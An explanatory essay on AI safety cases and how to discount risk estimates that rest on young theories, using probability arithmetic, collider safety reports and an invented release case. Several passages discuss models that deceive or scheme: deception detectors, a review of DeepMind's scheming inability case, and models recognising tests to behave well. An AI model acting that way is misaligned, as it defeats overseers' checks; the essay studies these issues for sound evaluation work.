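# How much weight to give safety arguments built on a young science

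## Safety cases and the theories they rest on

A safety case is a document that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer prepares one before a major decision, such as licensing a reactor or releasing an AI model. A reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a board or regulator then decides. The practice began in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown safety by following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) traces the change to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that following rules did not push anyone to assess the safety of the whole system. Under the newer approach, a system counts as unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

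Companies have started to write safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and many steps in those arguments depend on science that is only a few years old. For example, a regulator might read that a model is safe because of a new result about its internal workings. The discount is how much the regulator should lower their confidence in that conclusion because the result might be wrong. Some proposals express the discount as a probability and others as a fixed rule, but all of them need an account of where theory enters the argument.

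### From measurement to meaning

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) sets out a strict form of safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, for example that an aircraft's software is safe. Argument steps break it into smaller claims, and evidence supports the smallest claims at the bottom. Bloomfield and Rushby want two separate steps at that level. The lower step goes from the evidence to a claim about "something measured", and the upper step goes from that claim to one about "something useful". The upper step usually needs a theory to justify it.

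Their example of a crossing that nearly went wrong comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians in New York where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, so the fuselage seemed to need the armour. But the count included only planes that had survived, so it showed where a plane could take damage and still get home. Abraham Wald, one of the statisticians, recommended putting the armour where these planes had fewer holes. The count was correct, but the case for armouring the fuselage relied on a mistaken, unstated theory that damage on returning planes is a fair sample of damage on all planes.

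A sideclaim is the device for getting such theories onto the page. It states the conditions under which a step is valid, including that its theory applies. In logical form:

sideclaim → (subclaims → parent claim)

Each step has the logical form (sideclaim and subclaims) → parent claim, so the sideclaim is as necessary to the step as any subclaim. If the sideclaim fails, the parent claim may still be true, but the case no longer gives any reason to believe it. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step. For example, "We only counted the planes that came back" is a fatal defeater for a claim about all the planes.

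Bloomfield and Rushby keep theories outside the argument tree. Specialists develop and assess a theory separately, and the safety case cites it, with sideclaims that it is credible and that it fits the system. To judge credibility, they would look at factors such as the theory's authors and reviewers, accepted practice and previous applications. Once a theory is in wide use, reviewers can treat it as "pre-certified" and concentrate on whether the developer has applied it properly. This saves a great deal of work when the theory is good, but a new theory has much less of a record for reviewers to check.

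### A settled theory and a new one

The settled theory comes from software testing. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program's decisions. For example, a line of code might open a valve if the pressure is high and either the pump is running or an operator has overridden the lock. That decision has three conditions, and for each one MC/DC requires a pair of tests in which changing that condition alone changes the outcome. Four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations are enough.

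The tests reached MC/DC coverage, which the engineers use as evidence that the program contains no unrequested code. The theory supports this inference because the engineers derive the tests from the requirements and only afterwards check how much of the code those tests exercised. If the tests exercise every condition, no part of the program lacks a requirement to explain it. The method has known limits. A missing requirement produces no test, so full coverage will not reveal it, and a programmer can make the target easier to hit by splitting one complicated decision into several simple ones. The aviation standard DO-178C requires MC/DC, among many other objectives, for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

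A newer theory is that a particular internal signal shows that a model is deceiving. This theory comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network and how that produces its behaviour. The measurement might be that a detector reading the model's internal activity did not find the signal during a set of test conversations. The useful claim would be that the model was not trying to mislead anyone.

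To test that link, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks them. One reason is that deception comes in degrees. An opossum plays dead by reflex, while a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. The paper calls the poker player's kind strategic deception, and it is the dangerous kind in an AI system. Yet a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Other studies place a model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying, which makes it unclear whether the model is deceiving or playing a part. A prompt can even appear to change what the model believes, in which case a statement that looks like a lie may be honest.

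So a detector could score perfectly on the available examples but have learned to recognise reflexes or play-acting rather than deception. Smith and his co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, see ways to make progress, such as altering the scenario to check whether the behaviour changes with what the target believes. They expect the workarounds they examine to help but not to be enough on their own. Nobody can yet be sure that the examples of deception are labelled correctly, whereas with MC/DC anyone can check whether a test exercised a condition.

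A developer may also rely on a theory without noticing. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined a published argument that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The argument cited no outside theories but depended on an implicit one, that a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation. As counter-examples, the reviewers cited accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. DeepMind could reply that its case concerned deliberate sabotage, but the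 reviewers could not tell from the published text whether harm from mistakes was in scope, which a written sideclaim would have settled.

### What makes a theory mature

Theory maturity is the extent to which people have tested a theory, replicated the results and found that it predicts correctly in the range where they now want to use it. It has five parts, and a theory can do well on some and badly on others.

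1. Independent replication. Other teams, preferably ones with no stake in the answer, get the same result with their own tools and their own models.
2. Successful new predictions. Almost any theory can fit data that its makers already had. It earns more by forecasting a result before anyone has seen it, and most of all a result that would have been surprising if the theory were false.
3. Tested range against range of use. The reviewers of DeepMind's case judged that its stealth tests gave moderate support to a narrow claim about the tasks DeepMind had designed, and only weak support to the claim about the model in deployment. The test results were the same for both claims.
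4. Known ways of failing. A theory with a documented list of failures is usually in better shape than a theory with none, since an empty list tends to mean that few people have tried to break it.
5. Agreement among experts. This is the most indirect of the five, because experts can share a mistake, and because authors can overstate how much agreement there is. DeepMind's case put the label "expert consensus" on the need for situational awareness and cited two sources, which the reviewers read as supporting something weaker.

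For frontier AI, the third part probably deserves the most attention. Developers train new models to exceed what earlier models could do, so the safety case for each release tends to rely on theories outside the range where anyone has tested them.

A theory's age is only a rough guide to how much to trust it. An older theory has had more chances to fail, but its age doesn't show how well it was tested. DeepMind's case drew on the long record of companies preventing sabotage by their staff through ordinary supervision. The reviewers objected that this record concerns people. AI systems work faster and at greater scale, many copies can make the same error together, and they can produce more output than humans could realistically check. Centuries of experience with employees don't address these differences. Conversely, a theory can become trustworthy within a couple of years if rival teams spend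 that time trying to break it on the kind of system where people will use it. And because developers replace their models so often, a detector can perform well for three years and still be untested on the model now up for release.

### Chance and ignorance

The discount concerns only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and not chance variation. Bloomfield and Rushby mention two doubts that can remain at the end of a good safety case, and these happen to show the difference. In the first, engineers have built a system to survive two faults, but three might occur. If parts fail independently and at known rates, this is chance variation, and the engineers can calculate how often it will happen across a fleet. In the second, engineers have chosen a cryptographic key long enough to resist every known attack, but advances elsewhere might make it too short. The engineers can't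 assign a failure rate to this, because a better attack is either possible or it isn't, and they don't know which.

Chance failures tend to hit one unit at a time and average out over many. If a theory is wrong, it can fail for every key of a given length or every copy of a model at once, so spreading the risk over more units does not help. Research can reduce this epistemic uncertainty, though it cannot reduce the randomness of a fair coin. The distinction is less clear in practice than in textbooks, because the assumption that parts fail independently is itself a theory, and engineers have sometimes found it false.

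Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a safety case can rest on direct measurements of the system when epistemic uncertainty is low, but may have to rest on structural and theoretical arguments when uncertainty is extremely high. The discount for relying on a young science is therefore likely to be largest where the developer has the least other evidence to offer.

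### Safety cases for AI in late 2026

In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), the UK government's AI Security Institute listed the obstacles to safety cases for frontier AI and attributed them to a "lack of established theory and practice". It said that every approach to controlling very capable systems rested on open scientific questions, and that researchers disagreed widely even about whether such models would try to subvert their safeguards. The institute thought capability tests were enough for the models of the time, which could not do the most dangerous things. It did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models, and planned to produce sketches in the meantime, with interpretability as one possible source of evidence.

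Two years later the leading developers still describe full safety cases as a goal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which is another form of the tested-range problem. Bu Shuqing (2026), of the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported the procedure in more detail. A colleague from outside the group that wrote the case searches it for holes, called defeaters in the vocabulary of safety cases, and writes a dissent report. Each senior reviewer has a veto, and a new problem that could invalidate the case triggers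 a plan to pause the training that the case covers.

Some critics think the science is too immature for safety cases to work yet. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Without a "mature science of risk assessment", Westover expects reviewers to fall back on unprincipled judgement under commercial pressure, and companies to carry on as before with a stamp of approval. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, starts from safety engineering and finds that applying its standard methods to a highly capable AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. Both objections are to the immaturity of the theories that safety cases would rely on, not to safety cases as such.

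### An invented case

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer wants to release a new model to the public for a year. It has run an interpretability detector on the model and found no hidden goals. It has also forecast that the model still cannot guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The forecast comes from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, data or computing power.

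| | Detector | Scaling forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Something measured | The detector stayed quiet throughout the tests | A formula that fits the developer's smaller models puts the new one below the danger level |
| Something useful | The model has no hidden goals | The model lacks the dangerous ability |
| Sideclaim | The signal tracks hidden goals in a model of this size and training | The formula still holds at this size, and the test scores stand for the real ability |
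| A possible defeater | Researchers tuned the detector on role-play, and real hidden goals look different inside the model | The ability appears abruptly, or users draw it out with better prompts and tools |

According to the safety case, the chance of serious harm over the year is 1 in 10,000 if its argument is sound. That is lenient compared with the example in Buhl and colleagues, where risk becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Unlike this developer, Buhl and colleagues also leave a margin in their sketch for a year of better prompting and tools and for some additional training.

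The words "if the argument is sound" cover both side-claims, so the 1 in 10,000 figure assumes that the signal means what the developer thinks it means and that the formula holds. The case contains no estimate of how likely either theory is to be wrong, or of how much more dangerous the model would be if one were.

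## Putting a number on the chance that the theory is wrong

The most direct way to discount the developer's figure of 1 in 10,000 is to estimate the two numbers missing from its safety case and do the arithmetic. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how to do this for very unlikely disasters that could kill billions of people.

Suppose scientists put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They may have made a mistake somewhere, and their figure can't allow for that, because it is the chance of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The scientists have estimated P(X|A), the probability of X given A, while the person making the decision needs P(X). The argument is either sound or unsound, so P(X) is the chance that it is sound and X happens, plus the chance that it is unsound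 and X happens:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so anyone who assigns probabilities to these things has to accept it, and the disputes are about its inputs.

For an argument that looks solid, Ord and colleagues suppose a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if there is one, which together give a one in a million chance of catastrophe. The scientists' own estimate of one in a billion adds almost nothing, so P(X), the total chance of catastrophe, is just over one in a million, about a thousand times their figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than bad luck. Even scientists who call a catastrophe impossible are only setting P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, to zero, and the one in a million risk from a possible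 flaw remains.

The correction matters when the stated risk is very low. An extra 0.001% makes no practical difference to a risk of 10%, but it doubles a risk of 0.001%. It also pushes low estimates upwards, since almost any value of P(X|not A) is higher than one in a billion. (The same arithmetic pulls a very high estimate down.)

Nuclear engineers use the formula too. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls it "chain of confidence" reasoning and cites guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2018). The paper describes the equivalent of P(X|not A) as the risk absent the argument. This is the risk that a well-informed person would assign to the system if the safety case had never existed.

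They also give a reason to prefer numbers to words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure. Numbers can also mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that made too little allowance for ignorance. The managers treated P(X|A) as P(X).

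### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues recommend estimating each separately. To find the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers might take Newton's mechanics as the theory. Their model applies it to this asteroid, with measurements of its position, speed and mass, and a choice about which other planets to include. The calculations then turn the model into a probability. With T, M and C for success at each level:

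P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

P(C), the probability that the calculation is correct, is independent of the theory because people are as likely to make arithmetic mistakes whether or not the theory is right. The probability that the model is correct depends on the theory, as when Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat.

A false theory can still pass this test, because Ord and colleagues ask only that it be adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the decision requires. Newton's mechanics is adequate for asteroids but not for electrons in an atom. Barrett and colleagues make a similar allowance in their 2026 work on what decision-makers need to understand. They use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand, and they want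 developers to list these simplifications.

In the invented safety case, the theory behind the scaling forecast is that ability grows smoothly with computing power. The model is the curve the developer fitted to its own smaller systems and its choice of biology tests. The calculation is the curve-fitting. The usual precaution is to add a safety margin by assuming the worst plausible values for the curve. That helps if the curve is slightly off, but not if ability jumps in a way that no such curve describes. Ord and colleagues make the same criticism of conservative estimates in general.

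Ord and colleagues use track records to make rough estimates of the chance of error. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors, because some go unnoticed. For calculation errors, they look at hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to be careful but still get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases. They conclude that 1 mistake per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts.

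These rates come from medicine, and nobody should expect interpretability to match them. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Few errors of that kind would make a safe system dangerous. If an analyst counts them in P(not A), P(X|not A) has to be low, because it averages over many harmless mistakes. Combining a high error rate from one source with a high level of danger from another would exaggerate the risk.

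### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on two particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. One fear about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York, was that it might create a strangelet, a clump of an exotic kind of matter. If such clumps are stable and attract ordinary atomic nuclei, one could grow until it converted the planet into the same matter.

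An influential 1999 analysis by the physicist Arnon Dar and colleagues used evidence from cosmic rays, which collide in space all the time. If these collisions make dangerous strangelets, some should end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode. The rate at which astronomers see stars explode therefore limits how often collisions can produce dangerous strangelets. The analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year that the RHIC ran.

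That argument has about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis reported. Most errors would not lead to disaster, so this does not make disaster a million times more likely. But to keep the second term of the formula as low as 2 in a billion, P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million, and the analysis contains no argument that it is.

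Five years after the RHIC started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw that physicists had missed in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even in a universe where planets are often destroyed this way, any observers would be on a planet that had survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, using data on when planets form, they put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year, which is lower than the original bound. While this episode is good evidence that flaws survive expert review even in a mature science, it provides no evidence that they tend to conceal danger.

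People worried that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, might create dangerous black holes. The main safety analysis, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano in 2008, had three layers. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays would probably keep an electric charge that stops them inside the Earth or a star, so the survival of those bodies suggests that such black holes are harmless. If that is wrong as well, any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this design because each layer covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

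Ord and colleagues still did not think the safety argument was enough. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives in return for the experiment, then P(X|not A) × P(not A), the probability that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens, has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious error, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15%. They call it overly bold to assume so without a substantive argument.

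A physicist could answer that the figure isn't bold, since a flaw in one analysis of black holes doesn't make it likely that a black hole would consume the planet. Ord and colleagues accept reasoning of this kind for trivial acts. They argue that, because there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil could end the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. With the colliders, physicists had described mechanisms, though far-fetched ones. The disagreement is over how much a far-fetched mechanism should raise P(X|not A), and probability theory doesn't settle that. The mechanisms for AI are less exotic, since a model could help someone make a biological weapon without any new physics.

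### How theory doubt takes over

In the invented case, assume that the chance of serious harm over the year is 1% if either theory fails. The safety case's own figure, for when both theories hold, is 0.01%. With a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, the overall risk is:

0.01% × 0.99 + 1% × 0.01 ≈ 0.02%

With a modest 10% doubt about the science, the risk is about 0.11%, or about ten times what the developer reported. With 30% doubt, which is still unremarkable, the risk is about 0.31%, or about thirty times the reported figure.

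The chance that a theory is wrong accounts for half the total risk at 1% doubt and more than nine-tenths at 10% doubt. Suppose the developer spends a year on better tests and cuts its own risk estimate a hundredfold, to 1 in a million, without learning anything new about whether the theories hold. At 10% doubt, the overall risk falls from 0.109% to 0.100%. If the developer had spent the year halving the doubt about the theories, the risk would have fallen to 0.06%.

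Probably the best argument for writing the discount as a number is that it reveals disagreements that words can hide. Two reviewers might both call themselves "fairly confident" in the detector and the forecast, when one means 97% and the other 70%. Their estimates of the risk would then be about 0.04% and 0.31%. If they write down their percentages, they can argue about the difference. The board can also see that more test conversations would be a poor use of the developer's money.

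### The worst case

Engineers often apply a discount without calling it one, by gathering evidence for a strong claim and then relying on a weaker one to be safe. This happened in the early 1990s with Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its main protection system ran on software, which the designers wanted to fail no more than once in every 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted the software on that basis, and later statistical testing supported the weaker figure.

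Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asked when this kind of reasoning is justified. Suppose an expert believes that a system's chance of failing on each demand is below y, has doubt x about that, and will say nothing further. The most pessimistic reading is that the system fails with probability exactly y if the expert is right, and fails every time if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure is then at most:

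(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

This is the argument-failure formula with P(X|not A) set to 1. The result can't be lower than x, whatever the value of y. An expert who starts from a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs to be 99.91% confident in it to rely on a figure of 1 in 1,000. In the invented case, 10% doubt about the theory gives a worst-case risk of just over 10%. That is a ceiling, not an estimate, because hardly anyone would think serious harm certain if the detector turned out to be misleading. Bishop and colleagues themselves call the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone.

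The worst-case chance of failure falls quickly as a system operates without failing. If an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands, the worst-case chance that it fails on the next demand starts at about 1.05%. This drops to 0.085% after 10 demands without a failure and to 0.057% after 50, close to the original claim of 0.05%. It drops so quickly because a single success rules out a system that always fails, and each further success makes other very bad systems less likely.

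Bishop and colleagues require the demands to be representative of real use and the testers to notice every failure. Both conditions are hard to meet for an AI model with hidden goals. It might behave well because it has recognised a test, and if it deceives someone successfully, nobody records a failure. A few weeks without a known incident after release are evidence against the model causing harm at once. They are much weaker evidence against later harm, whether from a model that waits or from a user who needs months to build a weapon.

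### Seven doubts in one fragment

A full safety case has many steps, each open to doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine these doubts for part of a published template about cyberattacks. The template relies on the developer to watch for new kinds of attack after release. The paper expands the template's claim that the developer would detect a new AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

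This small claim needs seven judgements. Three concern the evidence, one for each stage, and three are sideclaims about that evidence, for instance that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. The seventh is a sideclaim that the stages follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues combined the judgements first by multiplying the seven confidences, and then by a method called the sum of doubts, which adds up the seven doubts and subtracts the total from 1. The second method gives a lower limit on confidence that holds even if the doubts are related. With made-up but plausible inputs, such as 60% for the detection evidence, multiplication gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim, while the sum of doubts gave a lower limit of zero, which guarantees no confidence in the claim.

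They then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven confidences are equal, each must be about 99.3% (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), and the two methods give almost the same figure. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach 99.3% on questions such as whether executives would really switch off a profitable product within a day. Even 95% is not a demanding target, because 5% doubt in the invented case would make the risk six times the developer's figure.

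Barrett and colleagues themselves raise a fair objection to both methods. Each new claim that is in any doubt lowers the total, so a developer who writes down 50 assumptions scores worse than one who makes the same assumptions but mentions only 7. Part of the low score therefore penalizes the developer for being honest about the argument.

### A panel of language models

One established way to estimate these confidences is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave the copies 40 different roles, such as economist or technology futurist, and set the model to produce varied answers. They stopped when the spread of estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. In calculating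 the final figure, they gave more weight to copies whose answers had stayed steady.

The test of the panel used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All were posted after 1 December 2023 and had since been resolved, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters and was better calibrated on this set, meaning that events it rated at 70% happened closer to 70% of the time. It did so even though the humans could use news from after the model's cutoff. The panel also seemed more likely to be wrong when the copies disagreed more, although this result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

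Good calibration doesn't mean that a forecaster can tell which events are more likely than others. A forecaster who gives every question the same probability, the average rate of "yes" answers, will be well calibrated. Fifty copies of one model also share training and blind spots, even if they are given different job titles.

The panel's estimates for eight doubts about the cyber template add to the suspicion. Seven of the doubts got between 62% and 73%, including the worries that threats may outpace monitoring and that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. The exception, at 19%, is the worry that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. The seven doubts may really be about equally strong, or the panel may give about two-thirds to any worry that sounds reasonable. Ten repeat runs produced similar numbers, but this shows only that the method is repeatable. Today's models are much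 more capable than GPT-4o-mini and might do better, but their estimates would still be hard to check, because a question such as "does this signal track hidden goals?" may not resolve before the developer has to decide, whereas Metaculus questions resolve within months.

### Multiplying by the sideclaim

Barrett and colleagues took their two methods from Bloomfield and Rushby. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because confidence shrinks at every level of the argument, so the top claim always scores very low and the result hardly depends on the argument's content. They trace this to confusing logic with probability. Logically, a claim needs all its subclaims to be true, but a developer can have different reasons for listing several subclaims, and the reason should determine how confidence in them is combined.

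If the subclaims cover different hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby take an average weighted by the importance of each hazard. If the subclaims are independent ways of checking the same thing, each one raises overall confidence. If they are stages that must follow in order, the confidences are multiplied together. For three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, overall confidence ranges from 55% to 99.7% depending on the formula. For the seven-day shutdown, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the original multiplication was correct, because each stage depends on the one before. Leaving aside the sideclaim about delays, they get just under 22%, so the new method still gives little confidence in that argument.

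The sideclaim gets the same treatment in every case. Whatever confidence the subclaims provide, confidence in the sideclaim multiplies it. In their software-testing example, an assessor is 80% confident that the tests reached the required coverage and 90% confident in the sideclaim. The assessor also takes off 5% for the inference from coverage to the absence of unreachable code. The result is:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684

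Confidence in a conclusion can never be higher than confidence in the sideclaim it rests on. In another example, two good methods of checking bring confidence to 99.5%, and a 90% sideclaim cuts it to about 89.5%. This limit is the method's most important feature for a young science. If reviewers are 70% confident that the detector's signal tracks hidden goals, this argument cannot make them more than 70% confident in its conclusion, even if the detector stays quiet through a million test conversations. Only research on the signal itself can raise that limit.

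This product measures confidence in an argument, but a board needs to know the risk of harm, so the two formulas work best together. Suppose reviewers of the invented case are 90% confident in the detector's sideclaim and 95% confident in the forecast's, and have no other doubts. If the two sideclaims are independent, the chance that both hold is 85.5%, which leaves 14.5% theory doubt and an overall risk of about 0.15%. They may well not be independent, since a new training method could undermine both theories at once. But however they are related, the chance that both hold must be between 85% and 90%, and the risk between 0.11% and 0.16%, so in this case the board can decide without knowing whether they are independent.

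Bloomfield and Rushby allow numbers only after reviewers have dealt with every serious defeater and judged the argument logically sound, to avoid the implausible results that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA found in a dozen earlier methods. They would reject an argument whose sideclaim had 0.01% confidence, but they are willing to calculate with one at 85%. Many claims in interpretability would fall somewhere between, and their examples don't show where to draw the line. A strict reviewer might therefore reject an argument built on a young theory before putting a number on it.

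### Can anyone know these numbers?

Many people who work on safety cases dislike numerical methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). Thirteen had a negative view of these methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced judgement to a single number, and others doubted the results. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that two of its reviewers weighed the evidence numerically. They found that doing so made them examine the evidence properly, but that the outputs "were not directly useful".

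The objection is strongest against P(X|not A), the danger a system would pose if the best available account of it were wrong, because people usually need that account to say anything about the danger. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values are out of reach, but reply that crude ones are enough to change a decision. They apply the same reply to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in 10 million, because a 10% chance of one in a million adds far more to the total than a 90% chance of one in a billion.

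The invented case is a fair test of that reply. Suppose the board will accept a 0.05% risk of serious harm over the year. The table gives the overall risk for a range of guesses.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Harm if unsound: 0.1% | Harm if unsound: 1% | Harm if unsound: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011% | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 0.019% | 0.11% | 1.01% |
| 30% | 0.037% | 0.31% | 3.01% |

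If the chance of harm from an unsound argument is 10%, the board should refuse, because even 1% doubt about the theories puts the risk over the limit. If it is 0.1%, the board can approve even with 30% doubt. A crude estimate is enough in both cases, as Ord and colleagues promised. In the middle column, the answer depends on whether theory doubt is above or below about 4%, and nobody can measure doubt about a new theory that precisely. The reply works when all the plausible guesses fall on the same side of the limit. When they don't, the board can't decide from the arithmetic alone, but it does learn which number it most needs to estimate more precisely.

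The developer can also change the inputs. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people reproduce the results independently and assigning a team of critics to argue that the danger is real. They think these measures could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. The developer can lower P(X|not A) too, by adding safeguards that would still work if both theories were wrong. One example is a quick and reliable way to withdraw the model, provided that the developer can be more than 22% confident in it.

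## Answering doubts one by one instead of counting them

Suppose a reviewer of the invented safety case has good reason to think the detector fails on models trained like this one. The reviewer could cut their confidence in the detector from 90% to 70% and recalculate. Many safety engineers would instead send the case back and wait for the developer to answer the objection. They think an argument has to be sound before anyone puts a number on it, and that the number is optional.

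In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out a full procedure for reviewing a case this way, leaving the calculations until last.

### Why soundness comes first

In civil aviation, a failure that would bring down an aircraft should be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of that aircraft type. That means roughly one failure in a billion flight hours, which testing alone can't establish. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n without failing is only about 50%, and a billion hours of tests would take about 115,000 years.

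Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, explains how regulators can reasonably certify aircraft anyway. Let p be the probability that a system has no critical faults, and q the chance that a faulty system fails on any one flight. The chance of completing n flights without a failure is:

p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

The second part shrinks towards zero as the flights add up, but the first part stays the same. If engineers are 90% confident that there are no critical faults, the chance that the fleet never fails is at least 90%, whether it makes a thousand flights or a hundred million. (Regulators certify many types of aircraft, so they also want flight tests and a good record from the first months of service.) The engineers' confidence has to come from reasons to think the design is right, and a gap in those reasons could hide a critical fault.

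AI models fit this picture badly. Few people would be 90% confident that a large language model has no critical faults. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to work out reasons for such confidence in a machine-learning system after the fact, because it lacks the kind of design that could supply them. Interpretability is partly an attempt to find such reasons inside a model that nobody designed piece by piece.

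### From a doubt to a decision

Reviewers using Assurance 2.0 start with the logic. An argument is valid if its main claim follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that a claim must be true if everything supporting it is true. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the step as either a mistake or missing a premise. For example, "the model passed 500 tests, so it is safe" needs an extra premise, called a sideclaim, that passing those tests implies safety. Reviewers can challenge the sideclaim once the developer has written it down.

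Nobody can be certain that the premises are true, so the standard is indefeasibility. Reviewers must search for doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts may remain, as long as reviewers know about them and are confident they don't matter. Developers can stop work on the case once it meets this standard.

The search for defeaters can begin with a hunch. A reviewer who is uneasy about a step attaches a doubt to it, which might only read "I think there is something wrong here". Somebody then investigates and either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a specific defeater. Until they settle it, the claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, though not as false. The developer can try to refute the defeater with a counterargument, which reviewers may attack in turn. If the defeater is right, the developer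 has to change the safety case or the system.

A developer may leave a doubt unresolved, as a "residual doubt", only if its risk is below an agreed threshold. That risk combines the chance of having misjudged the doubt with the worst harm that could follow. Small doubts also add up. If an automated code checker raises warnings that only a human can settle, ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

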